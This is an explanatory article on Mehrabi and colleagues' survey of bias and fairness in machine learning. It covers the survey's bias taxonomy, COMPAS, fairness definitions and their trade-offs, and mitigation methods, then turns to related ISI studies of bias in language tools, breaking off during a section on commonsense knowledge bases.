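# "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" and related research at USC's Information Sciences Institute

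## What is the survey, and where does it say bias comes from?

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) reviews research on how computer systems that learn from data come to treat some groups of people worse than others, and how researchers define fairness for these systems. Its authors are Ninareh Mehrabi, Fred Morstatter, Nripsuta Saxena, Kristina Lerman and Aram Galstyan, all of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, supported the work.

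"A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" first appeared in August 2019 as a preprint (a paper made public ahead of journal review). A revised, 35-page version (Mehrabi and colleagues, 2021) appeared online in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in July 2021. Anyone who quotes 23 types of bias from the survey is using the preprint. The journal version lists 19, in a different order and with some different examples.

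Machine learning is a way of making a program without writing out its rules. A developer collects examples with known answers, such as past loans marked "repaid" or "defaulted", and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs come close to those answers. The model then predicts answers for new cases, and if the known answers reflect prejudice, its predictions will too.

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids using as a basis for certain decisions. In the United States, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act list these traits for housing and credit. Bias can remain even when the trait is left out of the data. For example, a lender who uses zip codes but never asks about race can still turn away Black applicants at a higher rate, because where people live correlates with race.

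The survey's leading example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to offend again. *Machine Bias*, the 2016 ProPublica investigation that made the product notorious, reported that its maker, Northpointe, derives the scores from 137 questions, none of them about race. Some courts consult the scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and some judges have cited them in sentencing.

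### The feedback loop

Mehrabi and colleagues organise their account of bias around a feedback loop in which data shape an algorithm, the algorithm shapes what its users do, and the users produce new data. Their example is a web search engine. Suppose two pages answer a query equally well and the engine happens to list one above the other. Most people click the upper one. The engine logs those clicks, treats them as a sign of quality, and keeps the page on top, where it collects more. Eventually the logs show a large difference in popularity between two equally good pages because of the order in which the engine listed them.

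The published version sorts its types of bias by the loop's three arrows. It places seven on the arrow from data to algorithm, five on the arrow from algorithm to user, and seven on the arrow from user back to data.

Measurement bias belongs to the first arrow, from data to algorithm. It arises when what a developer records is a poor proxy for what the developer wants to measure. COMPAS uses a defendant's prior arrests and the arrests of friends and family as signs of criminality. Police watch minority communities more closely, so the same conduct leads to arrest more often there, and arrest counts overstate any difference in conduct. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives this example and adds that rearrest is also used to judge whether a COMPAS prediction came true, so the same mismeasurement can affect both the score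 and the test of the score.

Representation bias, on the same arrow, comes from who or what is included in the data. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, come from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India. Models trained on it do worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Proportional sampling may not fix this, as Suresh and Guttag point out, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would also make up 5 per cent of the sample, which may be too few examples for a model to learn from.

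### Pasta, body mass and Simpson's paradox

Aggregation bias comes from treating a mixed population as if it were uniform. One form is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in the pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. The survey illustrates it with an invented study of pasta consumption and body mass index (BMI, weight adjusted for height). People who eat more pasta tend to have a higher BMI across the whole study, but a lower BMI within each of three fitness groups.

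That sounds impossible until one sees numbers. These nine people are made up for the purpose:

| Fitness | Servings of pasta a week | BMI |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 4, 6 | 24, 22, 20 |
| Middle | 4, 6, 8 | 28, 26, 24 |
| Low | 6, 8, 10 | 32, 30, 28 |

Within each row, one more serving of pasta goes with a BMI one point lower. But a least-squares line fitted to all nine people rises by half a point per serving, because the less fit people in this table eat more pasta and have a higher BMI.

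Sampling bias enters when someone repeats the study and recruits one group more heavily than the others. If the new sample has four times as many people from the middle row, with the same values, the line through the pooled data becomes exactly flat. Its slope depends on both the downward trend within the groups and the upward step from group to group, and the extra people in the middle group add weight only to the downward trend. In the survey's own figure, the positive trend also nearly disappears, while the trends within the groups stay the same. A reader of the first study would conclude that pasta is harmful, while a reader of the second would see no sign of harm, even though the studies differ only in who was recruited.

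Real records show the same reversal. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, seemed to disadvantage women because a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants got in. Within individual departments, women did as well as men and in some cases slightly better, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This rules out the simplest charge, that individual departments admitted women at lower rates, but leaves open whether the university divided places among departments fairly. Mehrabi and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the right level at which to split the data, and there may not be one.

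### Users, and what they leave behind

Ranking bias is the easiest type to understand on the arrow from algorithm to user. People assume that a highly ranked result is relevant, so they click on it. Presentation bias is closely related. Users can click only on what the page shows them, so a system that learns from clicks can treat items they never saw as items they didn't want.

The survey uses "algorithmic bias" narrowly, to mean bias that is absent from the input data and added by the algorithm's design. One of its earlier examples fits this definition well. An advertiser wanted to show an ad for science and engineering jobs to men and women alike. Young women are a prized audience and cost more to reach, so an algorithm designed to save the advertiser money showed the ad to more men, without anyone needing to hold a view about women and engineering.

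The third arrow runs from users to data and includes historical bias, which data can carry even when the sampling and measurement are flawless. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Search results with the same share of women would be accurate but might still reinforce a stereotype, so whether to show that share is a question of values that better data cannot answer. By 2018, Google had already changed its results to show more women. Mehrabi and colleagues retell the example as a search for "women CEOs" that returned few women. That version no longer raises the question of values, because someone who searches for women should get women, whatever share of CEOs they make up.

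Other biases on this arrow are more mundane. In self-selection bias, for example, a candidate's enthusiasts are more likely than others to finish an opinion poll about the candidate. In social bias, a reviewer who meant to give a low rating might see many high ones and raise the score. This last example involves every part of the loop, because a website chose to display the earlier ratings and will then display the reviewer's raised one.

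### What changed between 2019 and 2021

The preprint numbers 23 types of bias in one flat list and uses the loop between data, algorithms and users only in a diagram, with the types attached to its arrows. The published version uses the arrows as headings and leaves out three types. One is cause-effect bias, the mistake of reading correlation as causation, as when an analyst credits a loyalty scheme for the spending of customers who were already loyal. The others are observer bias, in which researchers' expectations influence the results, and funding bias, the reporting of results that suit a sponsor. All three are hazards of research in general and have no obvious place on the loop, so the cut seems sensible.

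The revision of "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" reclassified Simpson's paradox as a subtype of aggregation bias, reducing the number of listed biases from 20 to 19. It also added another subtype, the modifiable areal unit problem, which is familiar to geographers. The same records can show different trends depending on whether they are grouped by street, district or county.

A smaller but more important edit changed the claim about COMPAS. In the preprint, Mehrabi and colleagues wrote that COMPAS gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants "with the same profile". In the published version, they wrote that it had higher false positive rates for Black defendants. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who were wrongly predicted to reoffend. These are different claims, and ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*,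 the technical companion to the news story, has separate evidence for each.

The false positive claim can be checked by counting. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 1,795 Black defendants had no new arrest within two years, and 805 of them (44.85 per cent) had scored medium or high. Of the 1,488 white defendants with no new arrest in that time, 349 (23.45 per cent) had scored medium or high. The count does not adjust for age or criminal record.

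For the claim about defendants with the same profile, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a model of how the odds of a medium or high score vary with several factors at once, to 6,172 defendants. With prior crimes, age, sex, seriousness of the charge and later rearrest held fixed, Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get such a score. That figure applies to a particular reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors who faces a felony charge and is not later rearrested. The published coefficients give him a chance of about 18 per cent if he is white and 26 per cent if he is Black. For an otherwise identical man under 25, the chances are about 45 and 56 per cent, a much smaller ratio.

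Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a score depends only on age, and younger people score higher. Two 22-year-olds always get the same score, so no one fares worse than a person of another race with the same profile. But Black defendants in the Broward data are younger on average, so they have a higher false positive rate, meaning that a larger share of those who don't reoffend get high scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) built such a model in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* and found it as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's error rates.

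Rudin and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's regression, mainly for assuming a straight-line effect of age. That objection is wrong as worded, because ProPublica's published table enters age as three bands, but bands have a similar defect in that they treat defendants of 18 and 24 as the same age. After subtracting their best reconstruction of how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues found that adding race barely improved predictions of the rest of the score. They conjectured that the score depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known, but they could not verify this because the formula is secret.

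The false positive rates are more reliable. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing error that left too many reoffenders in the two-year data, raising the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent instead of 36.2. The error barely affected the false positive rates, because they are calculated using only people who did not reoffend. The survey's revised wording therefore replaced a contested claim with a better-supported one. However, the survey kept the label "an exemplar of a discriminatory system", which unequal false positive rates support only under some definitions of fairness.

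### Does the classification hold up?

Much of the list is borrowed, with credit, from earlier work. Five of the 19 types come from Suresh and Guttag, who had sorted sources of harm by the stage of development at which they arise. Another five come from Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, whose *Social Data* (2019) catalogues what can go wrong when researchers draw conclusions from social media. Three more come from the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who had described bias on the Web as a cycle. Mehrabi and colleagues contributed a single loop that combines these lists with some further types.

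The survey combines lists of biases that were made for different purposes, so some of its entries overlap. "A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning" calls sampling bias "similar to representation bias", and its definitions barely distinguish the two. Population bias, which occurs when a platform's users differ from the people a researcher wants to study, is much the same problem, but it is placed on a different arrow of the feedback loop. The longitudinal data fallacy also has its own entry, illustrated by Reddit comments that seemed to get shorter over the years although they got longer within each cohort of users. This is another example of Simpson's paradox, with people grouped by when they joined instead of by fitness level.

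Some of the survey's entries name causes of bias, while others name symptoms. In the pasta study, the researcher left fitness out of the model (omitted variable bias), pooled unlike people (aggregation bias) and got a reversed trend (Simpson's paradox). These three labels describe the same mistake at different stages. Olteanu and colleagues separate the causes of bias from its manifestations, and they define linking bias, which concerns the networks that researchers reconstruct from users' connections, as a kind of behavioural bias. The survey places behavioural bias on the arrow from user to data, but linking bias on the arrow from data to algorithm.

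The survey's oddest classification is that of evaluation bias, which arises when developers test a model on an unsuitable benchmark. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4 per cent of the faces in Adience and 4.4 per cent in IJB-A, two standard test sets, so a face-analysis system can fail badly on these women and still score well. Mehrabi and colleagues put evaluation bias under "algorithm to user", a group they describe as biases that result from an algorithm's output and then affect users' behaviour. But the flawed testing happens before anyone uses the system. At a stretch, the category fits because a lax test lets a bad system reach the public.

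Deployment bias, in which people use a system for something other than its intended purpose, would fit that arrow, but it is the only one of Suresh and Guttag's six types that the survey leaves out. The use of COMPAS in sentencing is an example. After seeing Paul Zilly's scores, a Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal over a stolen lawnmower and sentenced him to two years in prison. Tim Brennan, who had helped create the software, testified on appeal that he had not designed it for sentencing. According to ProPublica, the judge then cut the term to 18 months and said he would probably have given the same term without the score.

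The survey addresses some of this criticism. It describes the types as "intertwined" because of the feedback loop, and places each one on the arrow where its authors thought it had the most effect. That seems a fair enough answer to the charge of overlap, because the categories in a catalogue need not be mutually exclusive, and Suresh and Guttag say that their own are not.

Knowing which arrow a bias falls on is less useful to someone repairing a faulty system. Suresh and Guttag describe an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague whose hiring model underrates women tries the same remedy, but adding more women's records doesn't help because the model learns from ratings that people assigned, and the new ratings are biased in the same way. The first problem is representation bias and the second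 is measurement bias, but both fall on the arrow from data to algorithm, so he could not have learned from the arrow alone that her remedy was wrong for his model.

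## How does the survey define fairness, and can its definitions be met together?

Judging whether a repair has made a model fair requires a definition of "fair." Mehrabi and colleagues list ten definitions from the literature. They sort most of these into group fairness, which requires a statistic to be equal across groups, and individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions. The group definitions are easiest to compare by counting people.

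Suppose a lender uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. A hundred applicants belong to a Blue group and a hundred to a Green group. If everyone got a loan, 50 Blues and 20 Greens would default, so the base rates (the share of each group that would default) are 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, the model flags 80 per cent of defaulters (its true positive rate) and 20 per cent of repayers (its false positive rate).

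| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Defaulters missed | 10 | 4 |
| Repayers flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Repayers not flagged | 40 | 64 |

### Definitions that compare groups

In the formulas below, A is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would default, Ŷ = 1 means the model flags the applicant, and the vertical bar means "given".

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

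P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender's model fails the test, with 50 flags against 32. A model that made no mistakes would also fail, because it would flag 50 Blues and 20 Greens. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They also objected that a lender could choose carefully among Blues and at random among Greens, and still pass as long as the percentages matched.

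Conditional statistical parity makes the same comparison among people who share some legitimate factor L, such as income:

P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | L = l, A = 1)

The hard part is deciding which factors are legitimate.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two definitions that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well:

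P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

For equal opportunity this must hold when y = 1, and for equalized odds when y is either 0 or 1. The lender's model satisfies both. The survey repeats the formula without warning that the protection equal opportunity offers depends on what Y = 1 means. Hardt and colleagues had in mind a welcome outcome, such as repaying a loan. If Y = 1 means default, equal opportunity only requires the model to identify defaulters at the same rate in both groups. It doesn't limit how often the lender wrongly refuses creditworthy people in either group.

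Treatment equality requires the ratio of false negatives (missed defaulters) to false positives (flagged repayers) to be the same for both groups. The ratio is 10 to 10, or 1, among Blues and 4 to 16, or 0.25, among Greens.

Test fairness, or calibration, requires a score S to mean the same thing whoever receives it:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = 1), for every score s

A flag is a score with only two values. Here 80 per cent of flagged Blues would default but only 50 per cent of flagged Greens, so a loan officer who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged Blues more harshly. The same model, with the same error rates for everyone, is fair by two of these definitions and unfair by three. (Conditional parity can't be judged without knowing L.)

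### Why the lender cannot simply fix it

Suppose the lender insists that 80 per cent of flags be correct in both groups and still wants to catch 80 per cent of defaulters. Among Greens, the 16 correct flags must then make up 80 per cent of all flags, so the lender flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly. There are 80 Green repayers, so the false positive rate falls from 20 per cent to 5 per cent.

The general rule takes three steps. Write p for the base rate, N for the size of the group, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flags that are right. The number of correct flags is TPR × p × N. The number of wrong flags is that number times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of repayers, (1 − p) × N, gives

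FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent, for Blues and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, for Greens. Because the last two factors are equal and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. A creditworthy Blue is four times as likely as a creditworthy Green to be wrongly flagged, which violates equalized odds.

Treatment equality now holds, since the Greens' ratio has become 4 to 4. Test fairness still fails, because 20 per cent of unflagged Blues would default, compared with only 5 per cent of unflagged Greens. If "no flag" also had to mean a 20 per cent risk in both groups, the lender could not flag any Greens.

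Chouldechova (2017) introduced the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* and used it to explain why COMPAS had unequal error rates for Black and white defendants, although its high-risk labels were right about equally often for both. She concluded that no instrument can have both equal PPV and equal error rates when base rates differ. This is slightly too strong, because if the lender's model flagged 40 Blue defaulters, 16 Green defaulters and no repayers, every flag would be right, and both groups would have a false positive rate of zero and still have a true positive rate of 80 per cent.

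Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent have the outcome. The second, balance for the positive class, means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the negative class, means the same for people who don't have the outcome.

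The lender's applicants can be used to illustrate the proof. Let x be the average score of repayers and y that of defaulters. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to its number of defaulters. So for Blues 50x + 50y = 50, and for Greens 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every repayer scores 0 and every defaulter scores 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and would allow other solutions.

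Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so a lender can't avoid the conflict by settling for nearly equal figures. The survey reports the conflict but doesn't mention either exception, and it advises readers to choose a definition that suits the context. That is reasonable advice, but the lender must still decide whether wrongly refusing a Blue applicant matters more than using a flag that means different things for different people.

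### Fairness to individuals

Two people can get very different treatment even when their groups' averages match. Fairness through awareness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) introduced in a paper of that name, rules this out directly. For a given task, a number d(x, x′) between 0 and 1 measures how different persons x and x′ are. A decision rule M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D is the distance between two people's probabilities. The rule is fair if, for every pair,

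D(Mx, Mx′) ≤ d(x, x′)

When there are only two outcomes, D can be the difference between two people's chances of being flagged. If the distance d between two applicants is 0.1, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Someone has to supply d. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they wanted it open to public argument. They also admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the hardest parts of their scheme.

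Counterfactual fairness compares a person with himself or herself. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Write Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction that a person would have received with A set to a′, and X for the person's other recorded attributes. Then the requirement is

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

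for every prediction y and every possible group a′. Changing the entry for race on a form is not enough. The analyst needs a causal model, infers the person's unobserved background from the data, changes the group, and works out everything that would have changed as a result, perhaps including the person's address and job.

This approach also casts doubt on the outcome that the group definitions take as given. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Those records have the same measurement bias as the arrest counts in COMPAS, so equalizing true positive rates for "arrested" would preserve the effect of uneven policing. They propose predicting from factors that group membership does not cause, which they say makes the conflict over error rates irrelevant. This requires a strong assumption about the causal model, because different models can lead to different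 conclusions about fairness and the data alone may not show which model is right.

Subgroup fairness, which lies between group and individual fairness, applies a group requirement to a large collection of subgroups. For example, a model might flag 30 per cent of Black women, 10 per cent of Black men, 10 per cent of white women and 30 per cent of white men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 20 per cent for each race and each sex, so the difference shows only when race and sex are checked together. The published version of the survey has a subgroup fairness column in its table of definitions, which the preprint lacked.

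### Leaving out the protected attribute

Fairness through unawareness requires only that the decision process not explicitly use protected attributes. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, still describes it as the dominant paradigm. It does not guarantee fairness, because a lender can meet this requirement and still discriminate indirectly by using zip codes, an example the survey gives.

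Suppose 80 Blues and 20 Greens live in one zip code, everyone else lives in another, and the lender refuses all applicants from the mostly Blue one. The lender never records anyone's group, but it refuses 80 per cent of Blues and 20 per cent of Greens. If repayers live in the two areas in the same proportions as the rest of their group, the false positive rates are also 80 and 20 per cent. Deleting the zip code may not help either, because other data can carry the same information. Dwork and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so hiding his own answer would have done little to conceal it.

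Leaving a protected attribute such as race out of a model can create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge them. A linear model that also includes race can subtract the part of the preference for red that is unrelated to aggression.

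The survey's preprint classifies unawareness as a form of individual fairness. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) justifies this by arguing that two people can be called similar when all their non-sensitive attributes are identical. In Dwork and colleagues' terms, the distance d between two people is then 0 if they match exactly and 1 otherwise. A rule that ignores race passes this test, but so does one that approves one applicant and refuses another who has the same finances but lives across the street in a different zip code. The classification is formally defensible, but this definition of similarity loses most of what makes individual fairness attractive. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) treats unawareness and individual fairness as separate notions, which seems better.

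### "Explainable" discrimination

Mehrabi and colleagues distinguish direct discrimination, in which a protected attribute itself leads to a worse outcome, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral attribute leads to one. They classify both as unexplainable and illegal, but call "explainable discrimination" "acceptable and legal". Their example of the explainable kind is the UCI Adult data, in which women earn less than men on average, which they attribute to women working fewer hours.

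An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose everyone earns $20 an hour, and men work 42 hours a week and women 36, so men take home $840 and women $720. An employer who raised women's pay and cut men's until both took home $780 would be paying women $21.67 an hour and men $18.57. The survey calls this reverse discrimination. The idea comes from *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (Kamiran and Žliobaitė, 2013), which presents methods for removing only the part of a difference that legitimate factors don't explain.

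The Adult data are a poor illustration, however. They come from the 1994 US census, and the outcome variable is only whether a person earned more than $50,000 (*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, 2024). *FairTest* (2015) found that 11 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men did. Women in the data work about 36 hours a week on average and men about 42, a difference of one seventh. That may explain some of the nearly threefold difference in the chance of high earnings, but probably not all of it.

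Hours may also reflect unequal treatment. For example, an employer might offer women only part-time shifts and then use their hours to justify their pay. Albinowski and Franaszek (2024), in *Minimum Hours Constraints*, studied firms in 19 European countries and found that policies on part-time work varied substantially even within the same sector, so a person's hours depend partly on the employer. This is not direct evidence about American women in 1994, but it weakens the assumption that workers simply choose their hours.

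An explanation also doesn't settle whether a practice is legal. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a seemingly neutral criterion can be unlawful under both US and EU law if it puts certain people at a particular disadvantage without justification. A zip code can statistically "explain" a difference in loan approvals just as working hours can explain a difference in pay, yet the survey treats the zip code as a means of illegal discrimination. The distinction depends on a judgement about whether each factor justifies the difference. Kamiran and Žliobaitė were more careful than the survey and left it to the law or experts in the field to specify which factors may serve as explanations.

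### Three places to intervene

The survey sorts correction methods by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing methods change the training data. The lender could resample its old records so that Blues and Greens default equally often in them, and a model trained on those records would probably flag the two groups at more similar rates. But 50 of the 100 Blues now applying would still default, so the formula for false positives would still apply to them. Changing the records makes most sense when they are wrong.

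Post-processing changes a model's flags without changing the model. The method of Hardt and colleagues keeps or changes each prediction with a probability that depends on the person's group. To reach demographic parity, the lender could cancel 36 per cent of Blue flags at random, reducing them from 50 to 32. But most of those flags were right, so the true positive rate among Blues would fall from 80 to about 51 per cent. The method also could not make 80 per cent of Green flags right, because random cancellation removes right and wrong flags in equal proportion, and half of the remaining flags would still be wrong. In *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) found that correcting a model after training can be far from the best solution, and argued for building the fairness requirement into training.

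In-processing methods change how a model is trained. A lender could, for example, penalise the model during training for any gap between the groups' false positive rates, though this would make it somewhat less accurate. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a more elaborate version, adversarial training, in which two models are trained together. A predictor estimates the outcome, and an adversary predicts the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary succeeds, the output carries information about the group, and training adjusts the predictor to remove that information.

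The information given to the adversary determines which fairness definition the method targets. For demographic parity, the adversary sees only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also sees the true outcome, so the prediction helps it identify the group only if it contains information about the group that the outcome doesn't. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people whose true outcome is Y = 1.

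Each training step changes the predictor's internal weights W in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P and L_A are the errors of the predictor and the adversary, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in W along which an error grows fastest. The first term makes predictions more accurate. The middle term is the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient, and subtracting it keeps the first term from also reducing the adversary's error. The last term increases the adversary's error, with a strength set by α.

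Zhang and colleagues proved that the method satisfies the chosen definition of fairness if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough. They acknowledged that most neural networks don't meet the proof's other assumptions. They also found the training "touchy". Their early models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they increased α gradually during training.

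They then tested it on the Adult data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Overall accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent, and the error rates for the two sexes nearly met:

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The survey describes this method but not these results, which are worse than the small loss of accuracy suggests. The new model correctly identified 327 high-earning women, up from 325, and 1,840 high-earning men, down from 2,062. The false negative rates converged almost entirely because the model got worse at recognising high-earning men.

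The same counts show that the definitions conflict in real data, where 11 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men were high earners. Before the correction, 73 per cent of the women and 75 per cent of the men predicted to be high earners actually were. Afterwards, the figures were 51 per cent for women and 78 per cent for men.

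## What did ISI researchers find about bias in knowledge bases and language models?

Programs that read and write text can also treat groups of people unequally. ISI researchers, including three of the survey's authors, tested several kinds of these programs from 2019 onwards. An early test concerned named entity recognition, which means finding names in a text and labelling each as a person, place, organisation and so on.

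In *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* (2019), Mehrabi, Gowda and three colleagues, all at ISI, collected the names Americans gave their babies each year from 1880 to 2018. (They call this census data, but it comes from the Social Security Administration.) They put every name into nine templates, which were the name alone and eight short sentences such as "Charlotte is going to school" and "Charlotte is a person". They then ran five widely used systems on the results: Flair, CoreNLP, and the small, medium and large models of spaCy.

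Every name in the test stands for a person, so any other label is a mistake. A Type-2 error is a wrong label, such as "location" for Charlotte, and a Type-3 error is no label at all. Type-1 errors include both. The team calculated each error rate in two ways: unweighted, which counts each name once, and weighted by the number of babies given that name. Suppose 1,000 girls are named Charlotte, 10 Isolde and 10 Thea, and Charlotte is the only name a system gets wrong. Its unweighted error rate is 33 per cent, but its weighted rate is 98 per cent.

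With the "is a person" template, all five systems had higher weighted error rates for female than male names on every type of error. The unweighted rates showed the same pattern, apart from four marginal cases. Among babies born in 2018, the five most common girls' names that Flair got wrong (Charlotte, Sofia, Victoria, Madison and Aurora) belonged to 39,471 girls. The five most common boys' names it got wrong (Christian, Jordan, Roman, Kaiden and King) belonged to 20,930 boys.

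The team describes its standard as statistical parity. Because every name in the test belongs to a person, this is the same standard as equal opportunity here. For the same reason, the usual objection to parity, that a perfect model could fail it, doesn't apply.

Flair made fewer mistakes when given a whole sentence, while some of the other systems did worse with a sentence than with a name alone. Newer versions were not always better. CoreNLP 3.9 left fewer names unlabelled than version 3.8, but many of its new labels were wrong, such as "June" as a date and "Messiah" as a title, and the total error rate stayed the same. When spaCy's medium model moved from version 2.0 to 2.1, its weighted error rate rose, on average by twice as much for female names as for male ones.

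Mehrabi and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Female names make up 62 per cent of the distinct names in the baby records, but only 42 per cent of those they found in the training portions of CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes 5, two collections of labelled text that developers use to train many such systems. This looks like representation bias, though the team did not retrain a system on balanced names to check. Another possible cause is confusion with place names, since all five of the girls' names above are also names of cities and Flair labelled all five as locations. Adding other women's names to the training text would not help Flair recognise that Charlotte can be a person's name.

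### Measuring regard

When a language model writes its own sentences, there are no correct answers to compare them with. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019) proposed measuring regard, which is whether a sentence presents a group of people in a good, bad or neutral light. Emily Sheng, Premkumar Natarajan and Nanyun Peng of ISI wrote the paper with Kai-Wei Chang of the University of California, Los Angeles.

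Earlier researchers had often measured sentiment, the overall tone of a text, which can differ from how the text portrays a person. For example, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has a positive sentiment but puts XYZ in a bad light.

The team wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupation ("XYZ worked as"). They replaced XYZ with "The woman", "The man", "The Black person", "The White person", "The gay person" or "The straight person", and had two language models finish the sentences. The models were the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and an older Google model.

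Three people then labelled each of 360 completed sentences, with "XYZ" put back to hide which group it described. The team kept the 302 sentences that a majority marked as positive, negative or neutral. Labels for sentiment and regard nearly matched in the sentences about respect, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be perfect agreement). In the sentences about occupations, the correlation was only 0.70, because people usually describe jobs in neutral words, even jobs they look down on.

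Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to label text automatically, starting from Google's BERT language model and using 212 of these sentences. It correctly labelled a little under 80 per cent of the 30 sentences held back for testing. That was more than 20 percentage points better than the alternatives they tried, but in a test this small, each sentence changes the score by over three points.

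They applied the classifier to 500 GPT-2 sentences for each group in each context. In both contexts, the sentences portrayed Black people more negatively than white people, and gay people more negatively than straight people. Women were portrayed more negatively than men in sentences about occupation, where "prostitute" appeared often, but men were portrayed more negatively in sentences about respect. USC Viterbi Magazine's *Uncovering AI's Biases* reported much less bias against men than against women, without distinguishing between the two contexts.

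Other researchers adopted the classifier, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) still uses it. But when *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) scored GPT-2's sentences about men and women for regard, sentiment and toxicity, the three measures led to different conclusions about whether the model was biased. *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021), which Sheng co-wrote, acknowledges that both the classifier and human raters may be biased.

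### Prejudice filed as common sense

A commonsense knowledge base is a large collection of everyday statements, such as "dogs bark", that programs use for reasoning. ConceptNet, which draws heavily on contributions from web users, stores its statements as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. GenericsKB consists of sentences from web pages. ConceptNet includes the triple (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest), and a sentence in GenericsKB calls lawyers a "registered menace to society".

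In *Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Southern California and ISI measured how common such statements are. They chose 329 target words for origins, religions, genders and professions, and collected over 100,000 ConceptNet triples and about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences about them. After turning the triples into sentences and hiding each group's name, they labelled every statement with the regard classifier and VADER, a sentiment program.

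They defined two kinds of harm. Overgeneralization means attributing a good or bad trait to a whole group. If S(t) is the number of statements about group t, and S⁻(t) the number with a negative label, then the negative score is

O⁻(t) = 100 × S⁻(t) / S(t)

The positive score O⁺(t) uses the positive labels instead. The team calls negative statements prejudice and positive ones favouritism, and considers both harmful because a positive statement such as "British people are brilliant" generalizes about a whole group just as an insult would.

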